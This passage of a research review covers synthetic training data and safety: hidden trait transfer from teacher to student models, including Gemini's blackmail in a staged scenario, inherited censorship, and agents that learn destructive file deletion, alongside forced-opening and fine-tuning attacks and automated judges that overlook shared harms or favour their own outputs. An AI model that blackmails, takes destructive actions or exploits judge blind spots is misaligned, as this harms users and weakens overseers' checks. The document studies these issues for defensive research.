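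Later training on unrelated data can erase the effect of synthetic documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents linking AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The lead disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training. The document format may not have caused the lead, since the documents supplied about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.19 million.

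### Unsafe answers from safe data

A model can also learn to do harm from text that contains nothing harmful. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial world of drugs and their effects where they could control every sentence. A statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as safe because patients need to know about side effects, but naming a drug when asked how to cause heart failure counts as harmful. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of the data, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then attacked them by forcing the opening of the answer or by fine-tuning on harmless data.

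| Pretraining data | Attack success, forced opening | Attack success, after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten with warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All mention of harmful effects removed | near 0% | near 0% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The training data stated safe facts in both directions, from drug to effect and from effect to drug. The models had apparently learned to reverse a fact, and could also reverse facts about side effects. Removing every harmful effect from the training data prevented this, but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

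Removing everything related to harm lowered attack success here but raised it in tests by Maini and colleagues. Filtering can remove knowledge but doesn't teach a model to refuse, which probably explains the difference. An attack in the artificial world succeeds only if the model knows the right drug, whereas a model in Maini's tests could fail by going along with a harmful request even if it knew little about the subject.

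The proposed remedy is the "safety reflection" in the last row of the table. A small classifier checks each stretch of about 100 words in the pretraining data and adds a short verdict of safe or unsafe. The text ends after an unsafe verdict. The model learns to produce these verdicts as it writes and to stop after writing something unsafe. Li, Tang and colleagues used this method to pretrain a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of web text. Running the classifier on that text takes roughly 12% as much computing as the training.

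The model resisted attacks better than a standard model and better than the one Maini and colleagues had released. Adding reflections during pretraining also worked better than adding them only in fine-tuning, raising the share of unsafe answers that the model flagged from 80% to 91%. The share of flagged answers that were actually unsafe fell from 98% to 95%, so a few more harmless answers may be cut short.

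The protection against fine-tuning depends on a company keeping control of the model, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out two measures used in the main tests. Those tests mixed about 30 of the original fine-tuning examples into any new training data, a small version of the replay used to preserve safety in later fine-tuning, and made every answer begin with a reflection. Without these measures, attack success rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful answers.

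## Traits that pass from the generating model to the trained model

A model trained on synthetic data can pick up habits of the model that wrote it, even when no single example shows them. Deleting the examples that show an unwanted habit often fails to prevent this, while replacing them with answers from a model without the habit works better. Some traits can pass even through plain lists of numbers, and this hidden transfer is strongest between models that share a base model.

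### Three habits of Gemini

In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team first asked which stage of training gives Gemini its safety behaviour. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had completed only pretraining and gave them Gemini's usual supervised fine-tuning (SFT). These models scored much like the production models, which had also been through reinforcement learning, on tests of misaligned choices, unsafe answers, over-refusal and cheating at coding. The team concludes that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT, and warns that this may not hold for other model families. A reader of the paper suggested another explanation, that Gemini's safety reinforcement learning is weak. Under either explanation, the SFT data is a sensible place to look for the source of an unwanted habit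 in Gemini.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), by Engels and Nanda, traces three "hereditary traits" that Gemini has after SFT and other models lack:

- Negative emotion, which a judge scores from 0 to 10 while testers repeatedly tell the model that it is wrong.
- Date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises documents from that year.
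- Blackmail, in a modified version of Anthropic's staged scenario.

The researchers compared Gemini's fine-tuning with that of Olmo 3, an open model without these traits. They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on four sets of answers. One set was the original answers from Olmo's data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the others. The base model and the prompts stayed the same, so large differences between the trained models must come from the answers.

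Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the student trained on Olmo's data. The Kimi and GLM answers showed a similar contrast. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on which model wrote the answers, so it probably comes from something in Gemini's own prompts or in the answers to them.

Olmo is a slightly imperfect comparison for blackmail because it almost never notices the opportunity. But the Gemini student trained on Olmo's data noticed it only slightly less often than the other students did, and was the least likely to act on it. Lack of ability therefore can't explain the whole difference.

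### Why deleting examples failed

The researchers next looked for the examples responsible. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they picked 540 prompts where one of the answers involved role play.

Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, and replacing the answers to the role-play prompts removed the blackmail. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. In the reverse experiment, using Gemini's answers to only these prompts and Olmo's answers to all the others was enough to produce the trait.

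The difference between deletion and replacement makes sense if the student fills gaps from the remaining data. After deletion, the student has no examples of what to do when a date comes up, and Gemini wrote everything else it learned from. Replacement removes Gemini's answer and also gives the student an example of a different response.

The role-play result suggests another reason why filters miss examples that raise the blackmail rate. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it tends to treat the scenario as role play, much as Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated it as a story. If so, the examples responsible needn't contain any blackmail, and a filter that looks for blackmail will keep them. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a public safety dataset also raised the blackmail rate. These examples all involved a refusal, which few developers would think to check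 for an effect on blackmail.

Google DeepMind considers seven explanations for why filtering fails.

| Possible explanation | Evidence from the Gemini experiments |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter | Still possible for date confusion and blackmail |
| The data has a hidden signal that works between models with the same starting weights (subliminal learning) | Unlikely, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights |
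| The student identifies as Gemini and copies what it read about Gemini in pretraining | Simple versions are unlikely, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The student infers an overall character from the answers that remain | Possible; date confusion rose steadily as the share of Gemini answers rose |
| The training prompts don't cover the situation, so the student falls back on pretraining | May explain negative emotion |
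| An odd selection of prompts teaches the trait | Can't explain date confusion or blackmail, which changed with the answers alone |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever data comes later | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail |

### The same pattern in open models

The Gemini work is an informal update on private models, so an open replication is valuable. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) had open-weight teachers answer 20,000 of Olmo's prompts and trained students from other families on the answers. The table gives results for two traits. Censorship here means the share of documented facts that a model denies when asked about subjects such as Tiananmen.

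| | Blackmail | Censorship |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 9B |
| Student | Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Teacher's rate | about 100% | about 44% |
| Student before training | 4.7% | about 1% |
| Student after training | 25.8% | over 30% |
| After deleting related examples | 26.2% | about 35% |
| After adding clean answers | 8.7% | about 5% |

The clean answers for blackmail came from Qwen3.5 9B, which rarely blackmails and rewrote the answers to 844 role-play prompts. The clean answers for censorship were Gemma 3's honest answers to 660 new prompts about China. When Qwen answered those 660 prompts instead, the student's censorship rate rose to 48%.

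The censorship filter flagged only 4 of the 20,000 examples, so the student must have picked up the tendency from answers on other subjects, perhaps on politics in general.

Conmy also tested whether a student inherits traits because it identifies as its teacher. A Qwen model trained on Gemma 3's answers gave more negative answers when told it was wrong. Removing every training answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names stopped the student from calling itself Gemma, but its answers stayed just as negative. The negativity was mild, averaging 0.68 out of 10 after filtering.

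Gemma 4's tendency to blackmail did not pass to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model at all. Where transfer did occur, the teacher and student came from different model families, so the simplest explanation is that the meaning or style of ordinary text conveyed the trait.

### Traits in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025. It is a transfer of traits between models that the meaning and style of the training text can't explain. In the best-known version, a teacher model acquires a trait through training or a system prompt and writes text unrelated to the trait, and a student model trained on that text acquires the trait too.

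*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The teacher, Qwen2.5-7B with a system prompt that tells it to love cats, continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student, which is the same model without the system prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists. It then answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

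To carry a trait, the numbers must differ slightly from those a neutral model would write. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposes that some numbers and animals are entangled inside the model, so that raising the probability of one raises that of the other. For 12 of the 18 animals tested, telling Qwen that it loves the linked number made it more likely to choose that animal.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a more general account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations. That vector changes which animals the model prefers and, incidentally, which numbers it writes. A student that learns to reproduce the numbers learns a similar vector, so it acquires the same preference. A different model would represent animals and numbers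 differently, so training it on the same numbers should not have the same effect.

### Why shared starting weights help

A short derivation shows why a student might learn a trait from unrelated data. Let θ₀ be the weights that the teacher and student share, and let L(θ) be a loss that is low when a model has the trait. Write g for the gradient of L at θ₀. The teacher acquires the trait by taking one small gradient step:

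θ_T = θ₀ − εg.

For an input x, such as a list of numbers, let J_x be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the model's output. The teacher's step changes the teacher's output on x by about −εJ_x g.

The student starts at θ₀ and trains to reduce half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, averaged over the inputs. One gradient step of size η changes its weights by

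Δθ ≈ −ηε × average of (J_xᵀ J_x g).

To first order, the trait loss then changes by g · Δθ, which is

ΔL ≈ −ηε × average of ‖J_x g‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's trait loss either falls or stays the same. It stays the same only if acquiring the trait left the teacher's output on these inputs unchanged. The argument holds even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait. The result has the same form for ordinary SFT if the student is trained on enough unfiltered samples of the teacher's text.

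For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Lowering a strengthens the trait, and the model's number output rises with a + b. When the teacher lowers a, its output falls. A student with the same starting weights copies the lower output by reducing both a and b, and the reduction in a gives it some of the trait. A student with different starting weights, whose number output rises with b − a, copies the lower output by reducing b and raising a, which weakens the trait.

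The argument assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, that the teacher has taken one small step, and that the student takes one small, ordinary gradient step. Real training takes thousands of steps on filtered text, usually with an optimiser that rescales the steps. In the cat experiment, the teacher's weights never change, because its preference comes from a system prompt. The argument doesn't cover that case, though Blank and colleagues' steering vectors may. The argument also gives only the direction of the change, which could be too small to notice.

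A simpler experiment suggests that the argument holds over many training steps. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a version in which a small teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits and has extra outputs that mean nothing. The student trains only to match those extra outputs, and never sees a digit or a label. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that such students recognised digits with 55% accuracy on average, where guessing would give about 10%. This accuracy came from a small bias that added up over many steps. The student's update favoured digit recognition on 78% of steps, but the average cosine between the gradients for matching the teacher and for recognising digits was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

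### A dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning in language models is a side effect of LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are thin matrices, r is the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. A rank-8 correction to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

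In the researchers' experiments, transfer peaked at intermediate ranks. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not pass at any rank. Transfer vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. If this result held generally, developers who use full fine-tuning could ignore trait transfer.

Nief and colleagues' finding doesn't appear to be general. They had used one learning rate for every rank, but the best rate depends on the rank. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, repeated the experiment on the same Qwen model with the rate tuned. Low ranks then transferred the trait well from 10,000 examples. High ranks needed more data, but every rank transferred the trait with 250,000 examples. Full fine-tuning approached the same level as the data grew to a million examples. The extra examples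 had to be new, since 40 passes over the original 10,000 transferred the trait less well than two passes over 25,800. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) likewise finds that more teacher-written data can make hidden traits easier to detect in the student.

Feng's result settles the conflict over full fine-tuning, because one successful run is enough to show that transfer is possible. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also disproves Blank and colleagues' claim that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser, which rescales each weight's updates. It reports transfer in a small model with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent. Still, number-like data probably poses a low risk to a developer who fully fine-tunes on a few thousand examples.

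Nief and colleagues' more practically useful finding is that an inherited trait can depend on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained with its default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in only 12.9%. Most of the effect came from what the model had learned to do at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. So a developer who tests a student with a different system prompt from the one used in training could easily miss an inherited trait.

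Tests can also miss a trait that is still growing. In one of Feng's full fine-tuning runs, the student almost never produced the word "cat" for the first thousand steps, though the probability it assigned to the word rose from the start. The sampling method discarded unlikely words, so the preference appeared in the output only once it was fairly strong.

### Transfer between different models

The derivation shows that shared weights are enough for some transfer under its assumptions, and Tang and colleagues found that they aren't necessary. They taught small Pythia and OLMo teacher models to prefer particular animals, had them write numbers, and trained student models on the numbers. They varied whether the teacher and student had the same initial weights, pretraining data order or source, size and architecture.

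A student counted as a clear case of transfer if it gave its teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than every control student did. Each control had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Clear cases | Median increase in clear cases (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
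| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was statistically detectable in every row, but it was far weaker between different models. The strongest cases between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability. Earlier failures to find transfer between models are consistent with a small effect, which is easy to miss.

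Part of the transfer came from how often each number appeared in the teacher's data. When the researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, but OLMo students kept only 5% to 36%.

Sharing a base model mattered less in on-policy distillation. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. The signal is less hidden in this method because the student receives the probability the teacher assigns to the word "bear" at every point, even though the text mentions no animals. Removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced transfer.

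*Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports transferring favorable views of Catholicism, the United Kingdom and Stalin between model families through normal-looking text that doesn't explicitly mention the subject. Other researchers call this phantom transfer. Such text could contain many faint associations that a filter misses, and Conmy wonders whether the filters in this work missed links such as London with rain or with fish and chips. If they did, the student may be learning from the text's meaning as usual, but from very weak evidence. Phantom transfer therefore doesn't contradict the finding that number lists transfer traits best between copies of one model.

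Google DeepMind treats the different starting weights of its two Gemini models as evidence against subliminal learning. Tang and colleagues' results weaken that evidence, because different weights no longer rule subliminal learning out. But the effect between unrelated models is typically so small that subliminal learning is still an unlikely explanation for Gemini's date confusion or blackmail.

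### Unsafe behaviour can pass on too

Animal preferences are easy to measure, but they are harmless, so they can't show how much a safety developer should worry about trait transfer. Two studies test traits that matter more for safety.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned teacher models to give one kind of harmful response, such as bad medical advice. They then used each teacher to train a student that started from the same safe model. The training prompts were harmless, and for the methods that used the teacher's text, Gemini 2.5 Flash removed any answer that looked misaligned. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table gives the share of test answers that were coherent but misaligned.

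| Model | Trained on varied everyday prompts | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Student after SFT on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Student after on-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The teachers averaged 83.3% and the original model 6.7%. The everyday prompts included requests for advice and summaries, so slightly bad advice may have passed the filter. That is much less likely with mathematics, where the rate still rose by about 18 to 19 points.

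The researchers tried filtering the student's own text during on-policy distillation with another model, Qwen3-14B. They discarded the 15% to 20% of samples that looked misaligned, but the student ended up as misaligned as it did without the filter. In this method the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, so filtering the text does not remove the source of the misalignment.

Askin and colleagues also found that the teacher determined which kinds of misbehaviour the student acquired, while the text determined how much. Training with an aligned teacher returned misaligned students almost to their original level of alignment, even when the data was unrelated to safety. They suggest that the models' earlier safety training made good behaviour easier to restore than to remove.

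In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents that use tools. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as producing reports. They discarded every plan that mentioned deletion and trained a student on the rest. They then gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a milder action.

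| Llama 3.1 8B | First action was destructive (single plan) | Runs that ended in permanent destruction (several steps) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The middle rows matter because fine-tuning on short plans made students act hastily, whatever the teacher preferred. The deleting teacher seems to add 34 points in the single-plan test when compared with the untrained model, but about 29 when compared with the teacher trained on reversible actions, which had the same tasks in the same format.

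The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% in the single-plan test, and the lowest is close to the control. Students nearly always obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy something, so the inherited habit mainly affected unclear cases.

A language model that audited the filtered plans removed only one of 1,200, and transfer did not fall. The keyword filter may have contributed to the transfer. It discarded 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and almost none of the controls', so the student could have learned something from which tasks remained. Heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation, because transfer also occurred in larger Qwen models for which the filter kept most of the plans.

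The evidence that this habit passes between model families is weak. A Qwen student of the deleting Llama teacher averaged 25.5% across three runs, up from 16.2% before training, but one run fell to 3.6%. With so few runs and such a wide spread, the difference could easily be chance.

Both studies deliberately gave their teacher models a strong fault. They show that unsafe behaviour can pass to the trained model even when the training data is carefully filtered. A teacher with ordinary safety training has subtler faults, and the studies don't show how much of those would pass on.

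### Reducing transfer

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, propose keeping the student close to its original behaviour early in training. Their method, liminal training, adds a penalty to the usual SFT loss:

loss = L_SFT + λ(t) × KL(original model ‖ student).

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its weight λ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero.

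The researchers tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Teachers with animal preferences wrote either lists of numbers or solutions to school mathematics problems. When students trained on the solutions, their probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by an average of 3.32 percentage points with ordinary training and 0.85 with the penalty. Their accuracy in mathematics improved by 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it. When students trained on the number lists, the animal's probability rose by 3.0 points without the penalty and 0.2 with it. Results varied between models, and Llama 3 8B lost 7.3 points of its mathematics gain with the penalty. Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing the model's early layers were less reliable than the penalty, which worked better when applied early in training than late.

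Penalising all early change is promising for teaching a skill such as mathematics, where any change in character is unwanted. It is harder to use in safety training, because the developer wants the student's behaviour to change. The penalty might slow the learning of intended behaviour as much as that of unintended traits, and the researchers did not test this.

Checking a whole dataset can reveal biases that checks on single examples miss. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) average the meaning of all the answers in a dataset, subtract the average for clean answers to the same prompts, and list the 20 topics closest to what remains. When an unbiased copy of the teacher wrote the clean answers, a topic related to the true bias appeared on the list 97% of the time, and topics related to a given wrong bias appeared 7% of the time. The figures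 were 57% and 11% when other models wrote the clean answers. The method identifies the general subject of a bias but not whether the bias is praise or criticism. Every dataset in the test was biased throughout, so a partly biased one would be harder to catch.

### Choosing a teacher

The experiments with animals and numbers are mainly relevant to how closely the teacher and student are related. Using an unrelated teacher makes hidden transfer through bland data much weaker, but the developer loses the benefits of training a model on its own answers. An unrelated teacher also offers little protection against habits that show in ordinary prose, as Gemma's blackmail and Qwen's censorship did.

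The experiments with unsafe traits suggest that the teacher's own behaviour matters more. A developer should test the teacher on behaviour well outside the subject of the dataset, because a model that writes good mathematics solutions can still pass on a tendency to give bad advice. Kutasov and colleagues chose the model that wrote their advice data for similar reasons. When a teacher has a known fault, the Gemini and open-model results suggest that it is better to have a model less prone to it answer the relevant prompts than to delete them.

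A model trained on its own answers can still pick up unwanted traits if a hidden instruction shaped those answers. Context distillation has the same structure as the cat experiment, with a safety instruction in place of the love of cats. Side effects of that instruction, such as excess caution, could pass through answers that look normal. A developer could check for this by training a second copy on answers written without the instruction and comparing the two models.

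Inherited traits may also last through several generations of models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained a chain of models, each on the previous one's output. Signs of the original trait dropped sharply at the first step and then faded slowly over nine more. By extending the trend, the researchers estimate that an internal measure of the trait would still be about half the first teacher's level after thirty generations, although that is far beyond what they tested.

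*Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices* reports that the effect is brittle and that no one can yet predict which traits a given dataset will pass on. Developers have to test the finished student, preferably over several training runs, under the system prompt it will use, and against a control trained on a different teacher's answers to the same prompts.

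## Shared errors and lost variety when one model family writes, judges and learns

The automated judge that tests a finished student model is often related to the model that wrote the training data. If both miss the same harm, it stays in the data and isn't counted in the unsafe output rate. Judges from other families only partly solve this problem, because capable models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Training on model-written text can also reduce variety, though in safety training the filters probably reduce it more than the repetition does.

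### When the writer and the judge miss the same harm

Suppose a model answers 1,000 requests that each involve some harm. It overlooks the harm in 100 of them and gives an unsafe answer. The judge also overlooks the harm in 10% of requests. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the model's, it catches 90 of the 100 unsafe answers and lets 10 through, or 1% of all requests. If it overlooks the harm in the same 100 requests, it lets all 100 unsafe answers through, or 10%.

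Real pairs of models usually fall somewhere in between. If each model misses a share p of harms, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If p = 10% and the correlation is 0.5, 5.5% gets through. The judge misses 10% of harms in every case, so a developer can't tell from its general accuracy how many of this writer's mistakes it will catch.

The same blind spot then distorts the test. Suppose a student's true unsafe rate is 30% before training, including 10 percentage points of harms that the judge never recognises. If training removes all the other harms, the true rate falls to 10%, but the measured rate falls from 20% to 0%. The developer would wrongly conclude that nothing was left to fix.

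*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) warns that systems that automatically revise answers using a judge's imprecise feedback can do worse than systems that change nothing, because the feedback also introduces defects.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share mistakes on multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models should agree more often than chance. But models from the same company agreed 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for their accuracy. More accurate models also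 shared more of their mistakes, even across companies. A developer who switches to a stronger judge may therefore get one that makes fewer mistakes but shares more of them with other models.

Those were mostly tests of knowledge. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models handle requests that would shift power, includes a small example of safety verdicts. Five people labelled 60 answers, and the majority marked six as harmful. The automated judge marked none as harmful, yet it still agreed with the majority on 90% of the answers. With only six harmful answers, the 95% Wilson interval for the share the judge would detect runs from 0% to 39%, and the human labellers agreed with each other only moderately. Even so, the researchers decided not to report the judge's harmfulness verdicts.

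Some harms seem especially easy for judges to miss. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting violence. *IatroBench* (2026) examines the harm from leaving out medical information that a person needs. If judges miss this harm, training could make models withhold more information while their safety scores stay high. *IatroBench* measured the models' behaviour and the judges' verdicts, but not whether training has this effect.

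### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may also prefer answers that resemble its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by the other models and by people. The models tended to favour their own. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own text better, the models also favoured it more. This suggests that recognition causes some of the preference, but doesn't prove it.

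A strong model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of the self-preference in capable models was justified. Unjustified self-preference was most likely when the judge's own answer was bad. Developers of a safety pipeline most need an independent opinion in those cases.

Newer studies separate bias from quality by comparing how different judges rate the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight anonymous answers to each question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly weakened this bias.

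Related models receive a smaller benefit. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open-weight models, and no judge was shown its own answers. Judges supported answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more than judges from other families did. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Familiar wording may therefore explain much of the bias, though this analysis can't establish cause.

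Precise criteria don't remove self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges check answers against yes-or-no criteria. On coding problems with objective tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as failed answers from unrelated models. This ratio compares two small error rates, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100. Criteria about emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy. The Llama models showed no strong bias toward themselves on that benchmark.

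### Self-preference in safety verdicts

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 prompts about risks to children, such as grooming and emotional dependence. Three of the models also served as judges. In an analysis of 7,489 verdicts that allowed for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, a judge's odds of calling an answer unacceptable were about 30% lower when the answer was its own. If other judges would flag 30% of a model's answers, the model itself would flag about 23%. This bias hardly affected the ranking of the models, whose failure rates ranged from 2% to 58%, but a bias of that size could account for much of a modest gain from training.

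*aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) reports a larger effect in mental-health conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave replies from Google's model an average of 4.14 out of 5, about a point more than the two other judges did. But Gemini was lenient with every developer's model. The paper's averages imply that it scored other developers' replies about 0.56 points higher than the other judges did, so its extra leniency toward its own family was only about 0.4 points. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not favour their own families. Gemini's general leniency may be the bigger problem, because it flagged 9.7% of replies in crisis conversations as failures, while Claude flagged 30.8%.

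*MHSafeEval* (2026) found no family pattern in a similar setting. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite agreed about harm in 60% of GPT-3.5's replies and 62% of Gemini 2.5's. But agreement rates don't show which judge was more lenient, so this is weak evidence against self-preference.

A model's safety ratings can also depend on how the conversation is laid out. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models often rated an action as safer when they had just taken it in the same conversation than when they saw it in a fresh one. Having a new instance of Claude review each answer, as Kutasov and colleagues did, is therefore a sensible precaution.

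### Preference leakage

A judge model can favour a student model's answers because the student learned from the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge comparisons between the students.

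If a student wins a share a of comparisons with its teacher as judge and a share b with the other judge, its leakage score is

(a − b) ÷ (a + b).

The researchers averaged this over the two students in each comparison. For example, a score of 23.6% would mean that a student wins 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other model does. The table shows how the average score for Mistral students, compared across GPT-4o and Gemini, changed as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the data.

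| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Model from an older series of the same family | 2.8% |

Leakage scores were close to zero in the comparison between students of GPT-4o and students of Llama 3.3. Leakage was also lower, at 5.2%, when students learned through DPO from the models' preferences instead of through SFT on their answers.

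The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' writing, but a small classifier correctly identified a student's teacher 82% of the time. In a later test, removing stylistic features from the answers lowered the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that much of the bias comes from style.

These tests measured general quality, and leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers. Leakage probably matters less when a judge decides whether an answer contains working malware than when it rates how well a model handled a delicate conversation. A developer who trains a student model on another model's careful, caveated refusals, and then has that same model grade the student, should be most cautious about claims of better refusals.

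### Model collapse in a simple case

Shared errors can do harm in a single round of training, while model collapse is a loss of quality or variety that builds up as each generation of models trains on the previous one's output. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to model collapse in 2024. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites their work among studies in which repeated training eroded diversity and the rare cases in the tails of a distribution.

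A bell curve, or Gaussian, shows how this happens. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes the procedure: fit a model to real data, draw a new sample from the model, fit the next model to that sample alone, and repeat. With M points in each sample, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

σ̂² = (1/M) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

Its expected value is (1 − 1/M)σ², slightly below the true variance σ², because the points lie closer to their own average than to the true one. Each generation repeats this loss, so the expected variance after t generations is

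(1 − 1/M)ᵗ σ².

With M = 100, an average of about 61% of the variance remains after 50 generations, but the median run keeps only about 36%. The average is higher because the variance happens to grow in a few runs.

Keeping the old data preserves most of the variance. Suppose each generation adds 100 new points to all the earlier ones, including the real data, and fits the next model to the whole pool. The fit in generation k then reduces the expected variance by a fraction of only 1/(100k²), because the new points make up less of the pool each time. About 98% of the expected variance remains, however many generations follow.

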